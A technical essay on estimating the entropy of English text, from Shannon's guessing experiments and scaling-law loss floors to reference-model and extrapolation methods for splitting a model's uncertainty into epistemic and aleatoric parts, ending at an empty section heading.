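In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon used a person as the predictor. The subject read the start of a passage and kept guessing the next character, one of 26 letters or a space, until the guess was right. With 100 letters of context, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

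Let q_i be the share of characters the subject guessed correctly on attempt i. Someone who guessed exactly as the subject did could rebuild the passage from the guess numbers alone, so the numbers contain the same information as the text. The entropy of their overall frequencies, −Σ q_i log₂ q_i, is therefore an upper bound on the entropy of the text. Shannon also proved a lower bound, Σ i(q_i − q_{i+1}) log₂ i. With 100 letters of context, the upper bound was 1.3 bits per character and the lower bound was 0.6.

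The gap between the bounds has the same cause as the problem in the four-answer example. Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess is right the other 20%, which gives bounds of 0.72 and 0.40 bits. These guess counts could come from text in which every context gives one letter a probability of 80% and another 20%, so the entropy is 0.72 bits. They could also come from text in which 60% of contexts have one certain continuation and the rest are even choices between two letters, so the entropy is 0.40 bits.

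Shannon's figures are also noisy. Extra context cannot raise the true bounds, but the measured upper bound rose from 2.2 bits with five known letters to 2.8 with six. The proof of the lower bound also assumes an ideal predictor, which the subject was not. Shannon judged from rough calculations that the bound was loose enough to more than make up for this.

In 1978 Cover and King asked people to bet on the next character instead of naming it. Dividing a stake among the possible characters amounts to giving a probability distribution, so the outcome of the bets yields a cross-entropy loss directly. *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles* (Kontoyiannis, 1997) reports that individual subjects scored between 1.29 and 1.90 bits per character, and that combining their bets gave 1.25 to 1.35. But the test passage was only 75 characters long. Kontoyiannis applied an estimator based on repeated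 strings to five 75-character extracts from Jane Austen and got values from 1.25 to 1.84 bits, so a single sentence is too short to give a reliable estimate.

Language models have since replaced human subjects as the predictors. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 925 stories from Reddit. At the paper's figure of 3 to 4 characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character. Like any measured loss, it is an upper bound on the entropy.

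### Reading the floor off a scaling law

To get below the losses that models have already reached, researchers extrapolate. They train models of many sizes on varying amounts of text and fit a curve such as

L(N, D) = E + aN^(−α) + bD^(−β),

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. As both grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, and E is what remains.

For example, suppose data is plentiful and three models, each ten times larger than the last, have losses of 3.00, 2.50 and 2.25. The second improvement is half the first. If the improvements keep halving, the remaining ones add up to 0.25, so E is 2.00. If the third loss was really 2.27, the same calculation gives an E of 2.07. An error of 0.02 in one measurement therefore changes the estimate of E by 0.07, and real fits have more parameters to determine.

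The best-known fit comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who introduced Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They trained over 400 smaller models and estimated E at 1.69 nats per token. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure. They refitted the same formula and got 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original team confirmed that the estimates differed because they had averaged the fitting errors over data points instead of summing them, which made their optimiser stop too early.

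A difference of 0.12 nats is large relative to the reducible loss, though small relative to a floor of 1.8. For Chinchilla, which was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the two fits predict similar total losses of 1.92 and 1.97 nats per token. The reducible part is 0.23 nats under the original fit and 0.16 under the corrected one, about a third less.

The standard error also assumes that the formula is correct. *Skaling* (2026) compares Chinchilla's formula with a rival on several sets of training runs. On one set, both formulas accounted for more than 99% of the variation in loss, but the rival's errors were about a third as large when it predicted the losses of models bigger than those in the fit. The rival did not do better in every comparison, but this result shows that a formula can fit the observed losses very well and still predict poorly outside their range, which is where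 E lies. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that the choice of formula, training setup and fitting method can change the conclusions.

None of this undermines Chinchilla's advice on how to divide computing power between model size and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the advice holds up under various changes to the analysis. But the best division depends only on how fast the two shrinking terms fall, not on E.

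### A fit to web text from August 2026

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated a floor for 96 passages of English prose from an August 2026 web crawl. They used recent text to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. A model that has memorised a passage can have a loss below the floor, since it no longer has to predict from the context alone. Each model saw up to 1,024 tokens of a passage, and they scored its predictions for all but the first 64.

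The fit covers 28 settings, each a group of two or more models of about the same size:

- three sizes of Pythia
- five sizes of DataDecide trained on C4, a collection of web text from 2019
- four sizes of DataDecide trained on Dolma, a mixture of web text, books, code and other sources
- five pairs that match a Qwen2.5 model with a Qwen3 model
- eleven sizes of Delphi.

The models range from about 70 million to 15 billion parameters. Within each family, the formula for the average loss of a group is

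L(N) = E + AN^(−α) + cN^(−γ).

The last term is the ensemble spread, the reduction in loss from pooling the group's predictions. The researchers measured it directly, fitted c and γ to those measurements, and then held them fixed. That left eleven unknowns: an A and an α for each of the five families, and a single E for all families because they predict the same text.

They found E by a procedure called profiling:

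1. Pick a candidate value for the floor.
2. With that value fixed, find the A and α for each family that best reproduce its losses.
3. Record the total squared error, measured on the logarithm of the loss.
4. Repeat for other candidates, and keep every floor whose error is close enough to the smallest one.

"Close enough" here means within about 26% of the smallest error, a threshold set by a standard F-test at the 95% level with 17 degrees of freedom (28 settings minus 11 unknowns). Profiling shows how far the floor can move when the other unknowns are free to adjust. A lower floor leaves more loss to be fitted by the power laws, and a slower rate of decline can often fit it nearly as well.

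The best-fitting floor was 0.31727 nats per byte, or 0.458 bits, and the profile range was 0.26019 to 0.35190 nats. The floor cannot be higher than a loss that some model has reached on the same text, so the researchers capped the range at the lowest such loss. This was 0.33373 nats per byte, reached by DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, a model outside the fit. The retained range is 0.26019 to 0.33373 nats, or 0.375 to 0.481 bits per byte.

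The table gives measured losses for large models, converted to bits per byte. The last two columns show the loss on recent text minus the central floor and minus each end of the retained range.

| Model | Loss on C4 | Loss on recent text | Reducible loss, central floor | Reducible loss, retained range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.692 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.089–0.195 |
| GLM-4.5-Air-Base | 0.651 | 0.555 | 0.097 | 0.074–0.180 |
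| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 0.638 | 0.539 | 0.081 | 0.058–0.164 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.621 | 0.527 | 0.070 | 0.046–0.152 |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 0.602 | 0.509 | 0.051 | 0.027–0.133 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | not measured | 0.491 | 0.033 | 0.009–0.115 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | not measured | 0.481 | 0.024 | 0–0.106 |

Uncertainty about the floor matters much more for strong models than for weak ones. The reducible share of the loss is between 64% and 72% for the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, between 16% and 34% for Qwen2.5-72B, and between 0% and 22% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. The highest floor in the range would mean that DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base predicts this text as well as possible, which is hard to believe, so the true floor is probably lower. The choice of floor also affects how much of the reducible loss an ensemble appears to detect.

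Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the result a sensitivity range rather than a confidence interval. The F-test assumes independent, roughly Gaussian errors of equal variance, and the weights in the fit were chosen to spread influence across model sizes, not to reflect how precise each measurement was. The range also leaves out any error from having only 96 passages.

### Why the floor depends on the text, the context and the unit

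On C4, the same procedure gives an estimated floor of 0.556 bits per byte, with a retained range of 0.461 to 0.602. That estimate is about a fifth higher than the one for the recent passages. The gap could mean that web text has become more predictable, but it could also reflect other differences between the samples, such as which sites they come from.

Entropy can differ even more between authors, so English has no single value that all of these estimates approximate. Kontoyiannis used the string-matching method to estimate 0.92 bits per character for the King James Bible, 1.78 for Jane Austen and 2.12 for James Joyce, using 500,000 characters of each. These estimates count any regularities the method missed as entropy, but the ordering is plausible.

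The floor also falls as the predictor has more context. This explains why DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has a loss of 0.481 bits per byte, below Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits per character. Shannon's subject saw 100 letters, while the model could use several thousand bytes. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that with 100 characters of context, the losses of four language models on C4 lie within Shannon's bounds.

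On C4, the losses were still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off, whereas on poetry they seemed to reach a plateau. Scheibner and colleagues say the C4 results are consistent with Hilberg's conjecture that entropy per character falls to zero as context grows without limit, although the decline is much slower than short contexts would suggest. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) also reports that long documents have similar statistical structure at many length scales, so there may be no natural context length at which to stop.

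A slow decline makes it hard to tell whether the limit is zero. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fits a different curve to the losses of four models and gets limits well above zero: 0.71 to 0.84 bits per character on C4, 0.69 on Wikipedia and 1.20 on poetry. These limits are extrapolated to infinite context but for a fixed model, so they still include that model's reducible loss. The floor of 0.556 bits for C4 is extrapolated to infinite model size, but with at most 1,024 tokens of context. Neither the limits nor the floor is the entropy of English with unlimited context.

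*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the entropy floor into a resolvable part, which richer context could remove, and a subjective part, which would remain.

The unit matters because tokenizers split text differently. The total number of bits a model needs for a passage is fixed, but dividing it by the number of tokens gives a different figure from dividing it by the number of bytes. On the August 2026 passages, Pythia's tokens average 4.70 bytes and Delphi's 4.92, so the same central floor is 2.15 bits per Pythia token and 2.25 bits per Delphi token. Comparing models by loss per token can also rank them in the wrong order. In the infinite-context fits for C4, DCLM looks worse than OLMo per token (2.70 nats against 2.40) but slightly better per character (0.71 bits against 0.72). Chinchilla's 1.82 nats per token therefore can't be compared with 0.317 nats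 per byte without knowing how many bytes its tokens contain.

### Why the asymptote may not be the entropy

E is the loss at which a given type of model, trained in a given way, would stop improving if the fitted curve held indefinitely. It can be higher than the true entropy for several reasons.

One is limited training data. All the Pythia models in the fit trained on about 300 billion tokens, so even an infinitely large one would lack what it could have learned from more data. The formula used for the 2026 floor has no data term, so E may include some of the loss caused by this missing knowledge. In the corrected Chinchilla fit, the data term at 300 billion tokens is 0.13 nats per token, or roughly 0.03 nats per byte. This is larger than the gap between the central floor and the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, though the comparison is rough because the training text differs. The problem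 should be smaller for families such as Delphi, whose larger models mostly trained on more data.

Old training text causes a similar error. More parameters won't teach a model about events after its training data was collected, but a predictor that knew about those events could use them to predict passages from August 2026. Tokens that no trainable model could compute, such as the prime factors of a huge number, also raise E without raising the entropy.

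The asymptote can also be too low, for instance if progress slows at sizes beyond those in the fit. Measured losses can't reveal this error, because they can only show that a proposed floor is too high, when some model goes below it. The 2026 range therefore has a measured upper limit, but its lower limit rests only on the fitted curve.

A floor estimated for C4 failed this test. In one comparison, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues kept an earlier asymptote of 0.437 nats per byte, but GLM-4.5-Base has a loss of 0.417 nats per byte on the same passages. Either the asymptote was too high or the model had memorised some of the text, which is quite possible because C4 has been public for years.

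### From the average to a single token

Even an exact floor would not be enough to determine how much of a model's uncertainty is reducible at any one point in a text, because the floor is an average. An average of 2.15 bits per token could mean that every token has 2.15 bits of true entropy, or that half have none and the other half have 4.3.

Some parts of real text appear to be much more predictable than others. Shannon noticed that his subjects' errors clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations are possible. Scheibner and colleagues found that as a one-billion-parameter model was given more context on C4, more tokens became almost perfectly predictable to the model, which accounted for about half of the fall in the average entropy of its predictions. These are the model's entropies, but the true entropies are unlikely to be much more evenly distributed.

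Subtracting the average floor from a model's entropy at one token therefore gives a meaningless number. Suppose a model spreads its probability equally over four countries after "Vänern is the largest lake in". Its entropy is 2 bits, all of it reducible, but subtracting the floor of 2.15 bits gives slightly less than zero. After "Vänern is", a perfect model might have an entropy of 4 bits, and the same subtraction would wrongly count nearly half of it as reducible. To separate the two cases, we need to estimate the true distribution in each context, either by using a stronger model or by extrapolating the individual predictions over model size.

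## Using a larger model as a stand-in for the true distribution

The simplest estimate of the true distribution after a given context is the output of a stronger model, called the reference model. If a small model spreads its probability over several countries when predicting where Vänern is, and the reference model puts nearly all of its probability on one, the small model lacks information that a better model can learn. If both models spread their probability over many next words after "Vänern is", the text could probably continue in many ways. The estimate is only as good as the reference model, which also lacks some information.

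### Labelling tokens by the reference model's entropy

Ahdritz and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for labelling tokens. They paired models from the same family, such as LLaMA models with 7 and 65 billion parameters, or Pythia models with 1.4 and 12 billion. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run both models on text that neither saw in training, and compute the entropy of each model's prediction at every token.
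2. Keep only the tokens where the small model's entropy is at least 2 bits and less than 3.
3. If the reference model's entropy at such a token is below 0.2 bits, label the token epistemic. If it is within 0.1 bits of the small model's entropy, label the token aleatoric-like. Discard all other tokens.
4. Group the labelled tokens by the token just before them. Within each group, discard random tokens from the larger class until the two classes are about the same size.

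Step 2 restricts the small model's entropy to a narrow band because the two models' entropies are correlated, and a classifier could otherwise predict the labels fairly well from the small model's entropy alone. Within the band, that correlation is negligible. The band has an upper limit because the reference model is less likely to be certain where the small model's entropy is very high.

Step 3 leaves a gap between the classes. If the small model's entropy is 2.5 bits, the token is kept only if the reference model's entropy is below 0.2 bits or between 2.4 and 2.6. This removes borderline cases, but it also removes most contexts that mix the two kinds of uncertainty. If the reference model's entropy is 1.5 bits, for example, some of the small model's uncertainty was probably avoidable, but the token gets no label. Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a version without the gap, which divides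 the tokens by whether the reference model's entropy is above or below 1 bit.

Step 4 deals with another shortcut. Language models are often uncertain after a full stop, for example, so a classifier could learn to answer "aleatoric" whenever it sees one. If 900 aleatoric-like tokens and 100 epistemic ones come after a full stop, discarding each of the 900 with a probability of 8/9 leaves about 100 of each. The full stop then no longer predicts the label, though longer patterns still might.

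Balancing the classes also gives the test set a far larger share of epistemic tokens than ordinary text has, because within the band the reference model's entropy is usually close to the small model's and only rarely much lower.

The main test text came from 71,586 Wikipedia articles, about 18.5 million tokens. Ahdritz and colleagues chose articles created between the LLaMA models' training cutoff and June 2023. Selecting by the date of the last edit would have let in old articles that the models had trained on. New articles also have a familiar format, so the small model's uncertainty is more likely to be about their content than their layout. Many cover old subjects, such as a comedy from 1844 or a German state election in 1924, so a model could have learned the relevant facts from other texts.

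The epistemic label is more trustworthy than the other label. If the reference model assigns nearly all the probability to one token in text it wasn't trained on, the smaller model's uncertainty there probably comes from missing knowledge. In the examples the researchers inspected, tokens with this label tended to be dates, people and technical vocabulary. They describe the other class as a catch-all that contains tokens where several continuations are plausible, tokens with both kinds of uncertainty, and facts that neither model has learned.

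### Measuring the divergence from a fixed reference

Comparing entropies ignores which tokens the two models favour. Suppose the next token names one of eight towns. The small model gives 24% to each of the first four and 1% to each of the others, while the reference model does the opposite. Both entropies are 2.24 bits, so the procedure labels the token aleatoric-like. But if the reference model matches the true distribution, the small model's excess risk is 4.2 bits.

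The entropy band also excludes every token where the small model is confidently wrong, because its entropy there is close to zero. Ahdritz and colleagues accept this because they assume the small model is reasonably well calibrated and rarely "delusionally confident".

Excess risk under log loss is KL(p ‖ q), where p is the true distribution and q is the small model's. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate it by replacing p with r, the reference model's distribution, which gives KL(r ‖ q) at each context. This estimate is a number of bits or nats instead of one of two labels. It needs no entropy band, and it can be large where the small model is confident.

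Each family of small models has one fixed reference model. The last column of the table shows the ratio of the reference model's size to that of the largest small model in the comparison.

| Small models | Sizes | Reference model | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's own byte-level models | 0.86 to 50.7 million | BLT-7B | about 140 |
| Pythia | 14 to 410 million | MPT-30B | about 74 |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 7 to 598 million | OLMo-7B | about 12 |
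| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 0.5 to 14 billion | Qwen2.5-72B | about 5 |
| Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion | Delphi 25B | about 2.6 |

Each family has its own reference model partly because KL(r ‖ q) compares probabilities token by token, which requires both models to predict the same set of tokens. The researchers matched the vocabularies before computing the divergence. For example, they removed the special symbols that BLT can output but the byte-level models can't, then rescaled the remaining probabilities.

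The researchers chose between candidate reference models by their loss on real text. MPT-30B had lower loss than GPT-NeoX-20B and DCLM-7B on 16 of the recent web passages, which the researchers then left out of the scoring. They also dropped the largest DataDecide model because OLMo-7B becomes a less reliable reference as the small models approach it in quality. The same concern applies to the largest Qwen and Delphi models, which are not much smaller than their references.

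### What the gap in loss leaves out

The error from using an imperfect reference model has a simple form when averaged over many contexts. The loss of each model is the floor plus its average divergence from the true distribution:

L(q) = H(Y|X) + E KL(p ‖ q)

L(r) = H(Y|X) + E KL(p ‖ r).

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the floor:

L(q) − L(r) = E KL(p ‖ q) − E KL(p ‖ r).

The left-hand side is the gap in loss between the two models, which we can measure on real text without knowing p. The first term on the right is the quantity we want, the small model's reducible loss. The gap underestimates this quantity by exactly the reference model's own reducible loss, and never overestimates it as long as the test text is new to both models.

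One example uses the Pythia model with 405 million parameters as the small model and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base as the reference. On the August 2026 web passages, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured a loss of 0.58780 nats per byte for Pythia, averaged over eight training runs, and 0.33373 for DeepSeek, a gap of 0.25407.

At the central estimate of the floor, 0.31727 nats per byte, Pythia's reducible loss is 0.27053, and the gap understates it by 0.01646, or about 6%. At the lowest floor in the retained range, 0.26019, the reducible loss is 0.32761, and the gap understates it by 0.07354, or about 22%. At the top of the range, the gap would equal the reducible loss.

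Weaker reference models miss much more. The table keeps the same Pythia model and changes the reference.

| Reference model | Gap in loss (nats per byte) | Share of reducible loss missed, central floor | Share missed, lowest floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.254 | 6% | 22% |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.248 | 8% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.222 | 18% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.193 | 29% | 41% |

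The share of reducible loss that the gap misses also grows as the small model improves, because the reference model's missing knowledge stays the same while the total reducible loss shrinks. With Qwen2.5-72B as the small model and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base as the reference, the gap misses 21% at the central floor and 54% at the lowest floor.

The labelling experiments include a pair of Pythia models with 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. The figures that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report imply that these models have losses of about 0.77 and 0.70 bits per byte on the recent passages. With the floor at 0.458 bits, the gap between these losses accounts for only a little over a fifth of the smaller model's reducible loss. Both models trained on the same text, which is years older than these passages, so that fraction might be higher on the text used for the labels. Even so, the aleatoric-like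 class for this pair probably contains many tokens that a better model could have predicted.

The average of KL(r ‖ q) can differ from the gap in loss because it weights each token by the reference model's probability instead of its true frequency. The gap in loss is the average of Σ p(y) log [r(y) / q(y)], and the reference-based divergence is the average of Σ r(y) log [r(y) / q(y)]. Across all contexts where the two models output the same pair of distributions, each token's logarithm is the same, so only the average frequencies of the next tokens matter. If those frequencies match r in every such group of contexts, the two averages are equal, and the reference-based divergence understates reducible loss by the same amount as the gap does.

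This condition is stricter than calibration of the reference model. It fails if the small model's output contains information about the next token that the reference model does not capture. Anyone with both models can check for problems by computing the two averages on real text. If they differ by a lot, the reference model's probabilities are wrong in a way that affects the comparison.

### Where the stand-in fails

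The averages above give little information about which tokens get the wrong label, and different faults in the reference model affect different tokens. The most common fault is probably that the reference model hasn't learned the fact either. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of an article that lists the population of Al Mudhafr Al-Asfal, a sub-district in Yemen, as 3,527. LLaMA 30B was uncertain about that number, and about the date of death in a biography that broke off partway through the date. Both tokens went into the aleatoric-like class, although a census figure and a date of death each have one right value.

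A stronger reference model would correct some of these labels, but Ahdritz and colleagues expect it to create another problem. Larger models also find patterns in text that seems unpredictable to a human reader, such as obscure idioms and archaic verb forms. Those tokens would then be labelled epistemic. This fits the definition of reducible loss, but a small model might have more trouble recognising these tokens as epistemic than a date or name it doesn't know.

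Memorisation causes the opposite error. A reference model that has memorised a passage will be nearly certain of every token, even where the author could easily have written something else. The procedure then labels the small model's uncertainty at those tokens as epistemic. The small model contains no information about which passages the reference model memorised, so these labels are noise to anyone trying to predict them from it.

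Some memorised passages cause no error. Nearly all texts that contain the first half of a famous quotation continue with the second half, so the true distribution is concentrated on one token and the reference model is right to be certain. The error arises when the model has memorised a passage that appeared once, in an article or a private blog, and could have continued in other ways.

Memorisation can also push the reference model's loss below the floor, which breaks the guarantee that the gap in loss never overstates reducible loss. Using new text reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used only web passages that contained a date from June to August 2026, but they point out that such pages can still include older quotations and standard phrases.

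A reference model can also be confidently wrong. If it gives 99% to Finland after "Vänern is the largest lake in" and the small model is unsure, the procedure labels the token epistemic. The label is still correct because the question has one answer, Sweden. The label doesn't require replacing the small model's word with the reference model's, which would be a mistake here.

The divergence is more vulnerable to errors in the reference model than the measured gap in loss is. Suppose there are two possible answers, the small model gives 99% to the right one, and the reference model gives 99% to the wrong one. The small model's true excess risk is 0.014 bits, but KL(r ‖ q) is 6.5 bits. The measured gap in loss would reveal the mistake, because the reference model's loss on the right answer is 6.6 bits higher than the small model's. If both models give 99% to the same wrong answer, both measures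 are zero and the error goes undetected.

### References that differ in training data, tokenizer or tuning

Within the LLaMA and Pythia families, the small and large models have the same vocabulary and much the same architecture and training data, so most of the difference between their predictions comes from scale. If the reference model comes from another family, the difference also reflects their training data. For example, a reference model trained mostly on American news would give "color" a higher probability than "colour". If the small model was trained on British books, the divergence between them at that word would count as ignorance, even though the small model's predictions are right for British text.

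Whether that counts as ignorance depends on where the test text comes from. If it comes from American news, the small model is missing something that would help it predict. This is a good reason to choose the reference model by its loss on the test text, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did for Pythia, and not by its size or reputation. They also warn that the share of reducible loss an ensemble appears to detect depends on the reference model.

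We can't compute KL(r ‖ q) directly if the reference model has a different tokenizer. One model might have a single token for "lakes" where another has "lake" followed by "s". The second model could then assign all its probability to "lake" as the next token and still split its probability between singular and plural at the token after, so even the entropies aren't comparable. Loss per byte is comparable across tokenizers, and the comparison of Pythia with DeepSeek uses it, but it gives only the average gap. To label single tokens, we would have to convert both models' predictions to common units such as whole words or bytes.

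Post-trained models are poor references for a different reason. They are often much more certain than the frequencies in text justify, so they would make open contexts look as if they had one right continuation. Ahdritz and colleagues did test a chat version of Llama 2, but as the small model, with a 70-billion-parameter reference that had no chat tuning. Overconfidence in the small model mostly changes which tokens fall into the entropy band, while in the reference it changes the labels.

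### An attempt to build true labels

All of these errors would be easier to measure with labels that didn't come from a model. Ahdritz and colleagues tried to create some from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database of facts. They picked relations where many items share one answer, such as places and the countries they are in, and wrote prompts in both directions. Uncertainty about "Stockholm is located in" should be epistemic because it has only one right continuation, while uncertainty about "Sweden is home to" should be aleatoric because it has many. They kept a prompt of the second kind only if Wikidata listed at least five right answers.

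The attempt failed. The researchers couldn't write a varied enough set of prompts, and the models didn't behave as expected on the prompts they did write. Wikidata's categories were often so broad that it was hard to phrase a natural prompt in both directions. The researchers suggest using narrower categories, having language models write more of the prompts, and removing prompts that the large model answers wrongly. But removing those prompts would make the labels depend on the large model, when they were meant to be independent of it.

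Even if the Wikidata approach had worked, it would have addressed only part of the problem. Wikidata can show that "Sweden is home to" has many correct completions, but not how often each one follows in real text. A model that can name only two Swedish towns would be uncertain both because it lacks knowledge and because the prompt has many correct completions, yet this approach would still class the prompt as purely aleatoric.

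### How people predict the next word

Researchers can also get several continuations of the same context by asking people for them. The Provo Corpus contains 55 short English passages from news, fiction and science. At each of 2,687 points in these passages, about 40 people saw the text so far and wrote down a next word. The share of people who gave each word forms a distribution that can be compared with a model's.

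Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, compared these answers with words sampled from language models. They measured the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The average distance between answers from two halves of the same group of people was 0.42, because small samples of open-ended answers differ a lot by chance.

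The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, had a distance of 0.64 from the human answers, and BLOOM, with 176 billion, had a distance of 0.61. BLOOM was hardly any closer despite being more than a thousand times larger, though the comparison is rough because its figure comes from about a quarter of the contexts and far fewer samples per context. GPT-2 did worst where the text was most open-ended, and Ilia and Aziz found that they had to replace about 60% of its distributions with human ones before its distances looked like those between groups of people.

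The frequencies of people's guesses are not the frequencies of words in text, so this is weaker evidence against using a larger model as the true distribution than it first seems. Suppose everyone thinks that "the" has a 60% chance of coming next and "a" a 40% chance. If each person writes down the likelier word, they all write "the", and the distribution of their guesses has zero entropy. People may also guess a vivid noun that comes to mind instead of a more likely function word.

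The same study contains some evidence that GPT-2's probabilities fit the text better than the human answers do. Ilia and Aziz computed the expected calibration error, treating the word in the original passage as the right answer. The error was 0.14 for the human answers, 0.07 for BLOOM and 0.02 for GPT-2. They conclude that this measure is unreliable where several answers are reasonable, and it is indeed based only on the most popular answer. But the words that authors wrote are the relevant outcomes for judging what a reference model approximates.

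A follow-up experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) trained GPT-2 and an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on part of the Provo Corpus and tested them on the rest. The distance between two groups of people on the test contexts was 0.443.

| Training on the Provo Corpus | GPT-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 0.812 |
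| The original passages | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| The most common human answer at each point | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All the human answers | 0.550 | 0.499 |

More training on the passages made almost no difference, so unfamiliarity with that kind of text doesn't explain the distance between the models' predictions and people's guesses. Training on the guesses did reduce it. Groot and colleagues test the explanation that models rarely see several continuations of the same context. That may be part of the reason, but the results also fit the simpler explanation that guessing the next word and writing it are different tasks, and that models need examples of guessing to imitate it. After training on all the guesses, Mistral became worse at factual questions with one right answer. A reference model tuned to match human guesses might therefore be worse at identifying knowable tokens.

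The human comparison supports the warning about post-trained references. ChatGPT's distance from the human answers was 0.76 when Ilia and Aziz asked it for one word at a time, and 0.82 when they asked for a list of 40. Both distances were larger than either base model's.

### Why larger models predict reading times worse

Research on reading shows more clearly how larger models' predictions diverge from people's. Readers tend to slow down at words they did not expect. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative log of the probability a model gave it, which is also the model's loss on that word. Until about 2022, most studies found that better language models also predicted reading times better.

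Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite for 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. In every family, the smallest model predicted reading times best, and the fit got steadily worse as the models grew. This held both for 181 people reading ten stories at their own pace and for eye-tracking data from ten people reading newspaper editorials.

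The larger models erred systematically by giving nouns and adjectives, especially names, such high probabilities that readers took longer over these words than the models' surprisal predicted. Oh and Schuler attribute this to memorised sequences and to detailed knowledge of many subjects that human readers don't have. Ahdritz and colleagues' procedure labels much the same words epistemic. A large model can predict a name or a technical term that a small model or an ordinary reader would not.

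Later work has mostly confirmed the effect and narrowed down its cause. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh and Schuler (2023) varied model size and training data separately. Most models predicted reading times best after about two billion training tokens and then got worse. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion. The amount of training data therefore seems to matter more than model size. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) concludes that the effect does not come from models having seen the test passages in training.

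Rare words seem to account for much of why larger models predict human reading times less well. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of Chinese reading, summarises the explanation that larger models learn associations for rare words that are too complex for people. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extends the finding from reading times to brain scans. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) finds that models predict reading times best when their predictions resemble simple counts of short word sequences. It also notes that people first learn language mainly from speech, much of it addressed to children, which is very different from a model's training text.

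Some researchers still think that better models fit human data better, and several studies that use a model's internal activations instead of its surprisal support them. But larger models have more activations, which gives a regression more predictors. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025) controlled for this and again found that larger models predicted human data worse.

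Larger models are still better estimates of the true distribution of text, as their lower loss on new passages shows. But labeling a token epistemic means only that a predictor trained on enough text could have got it right. A human expert might still find it unpredictable. A smaller model is better for highlighting words that would surprise a typical reader.

The true distribution reflects how often claims appear in text, whether or not they are correct. If most web pages on a topic repeat the same false claim, the true next-token distribution favours that claim, and so does a good reference model. A small model that repeats the claim with the right frequency has no excess risk. If it instead splits its probability more evenly between the false claim and the correct one, the method labels its uncertainty epistemic.

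## Extrapolating each prediction to an infinitely large model

Even the reference model lacks some knowledge, and comparing it with one small model doesn't show how much. With several models of increasing size, the predictions at each token form a trend, which can be extended past the largest model to estimate what an infinitely large model of that family would predict. Scaling laws use the same idea to estimate a loss floor, but they fit losses averaged over a whole body of text. A curve for a single token is noisier because it lacks that averaging.

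### Fitting a curve to entropy

In *REAL Sampling* (2024), Chang, Peng and colleagues extrapolate the entropy of each prediction. They measured it by running seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on the same text. The average entropy fell steadily with model size, and the smallest model had higher entropy than the largest in 90.2% of contexts.

They describe the entropy at one context as a function of s, the logarithm of model size:

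e(s) = z + b [a₀.₅/x^0.5 + a₁/x + a₂/x² + … + a_K/x^K], with x = max(1, q(s − g)).

No parameter can be negative, so the curve never rises. It is flat for small models, then falls towards z. The limit z, called the asymptotic entropy, is the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The residual entropy is the largest available model's entropy minus z. Chang and colleagues read a high residual as a warning that the model is about to make something up.

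A simpler curve, which they also tried, falls exponentially in s. If each model is ten times larger than the last, every drop in entropy is then a fixed fraction of the one before. Suppose three models have these entropies, in bits:

| Context | 70 million | 700 million | 7 billion | Asymptotic entropy | Residual entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Vänern is the largest lake in" | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
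| "Vänern is" | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

In the first row the drops are 0.8 and 0.6, so each is three quarters of the one before. The remaining drops add up to 0.6 × 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 1.8 bits, which brings the entropy down to zero. In the second row the drops halve, and only 0.1 bits remain.

The calculation is very sensitive to noise. If the largest model's entropy in the first row were 1.9 bits instead of 1.8, the asymptote would be 1.07 bits, about the entropy of two equally likely answers. The result also depends on the choice of curve. A curve with only the a₁/x term passes exactly through all three points in the second row but levels off at 2.6 bits, which triples the residual.

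### Learning the curves with a tiny model

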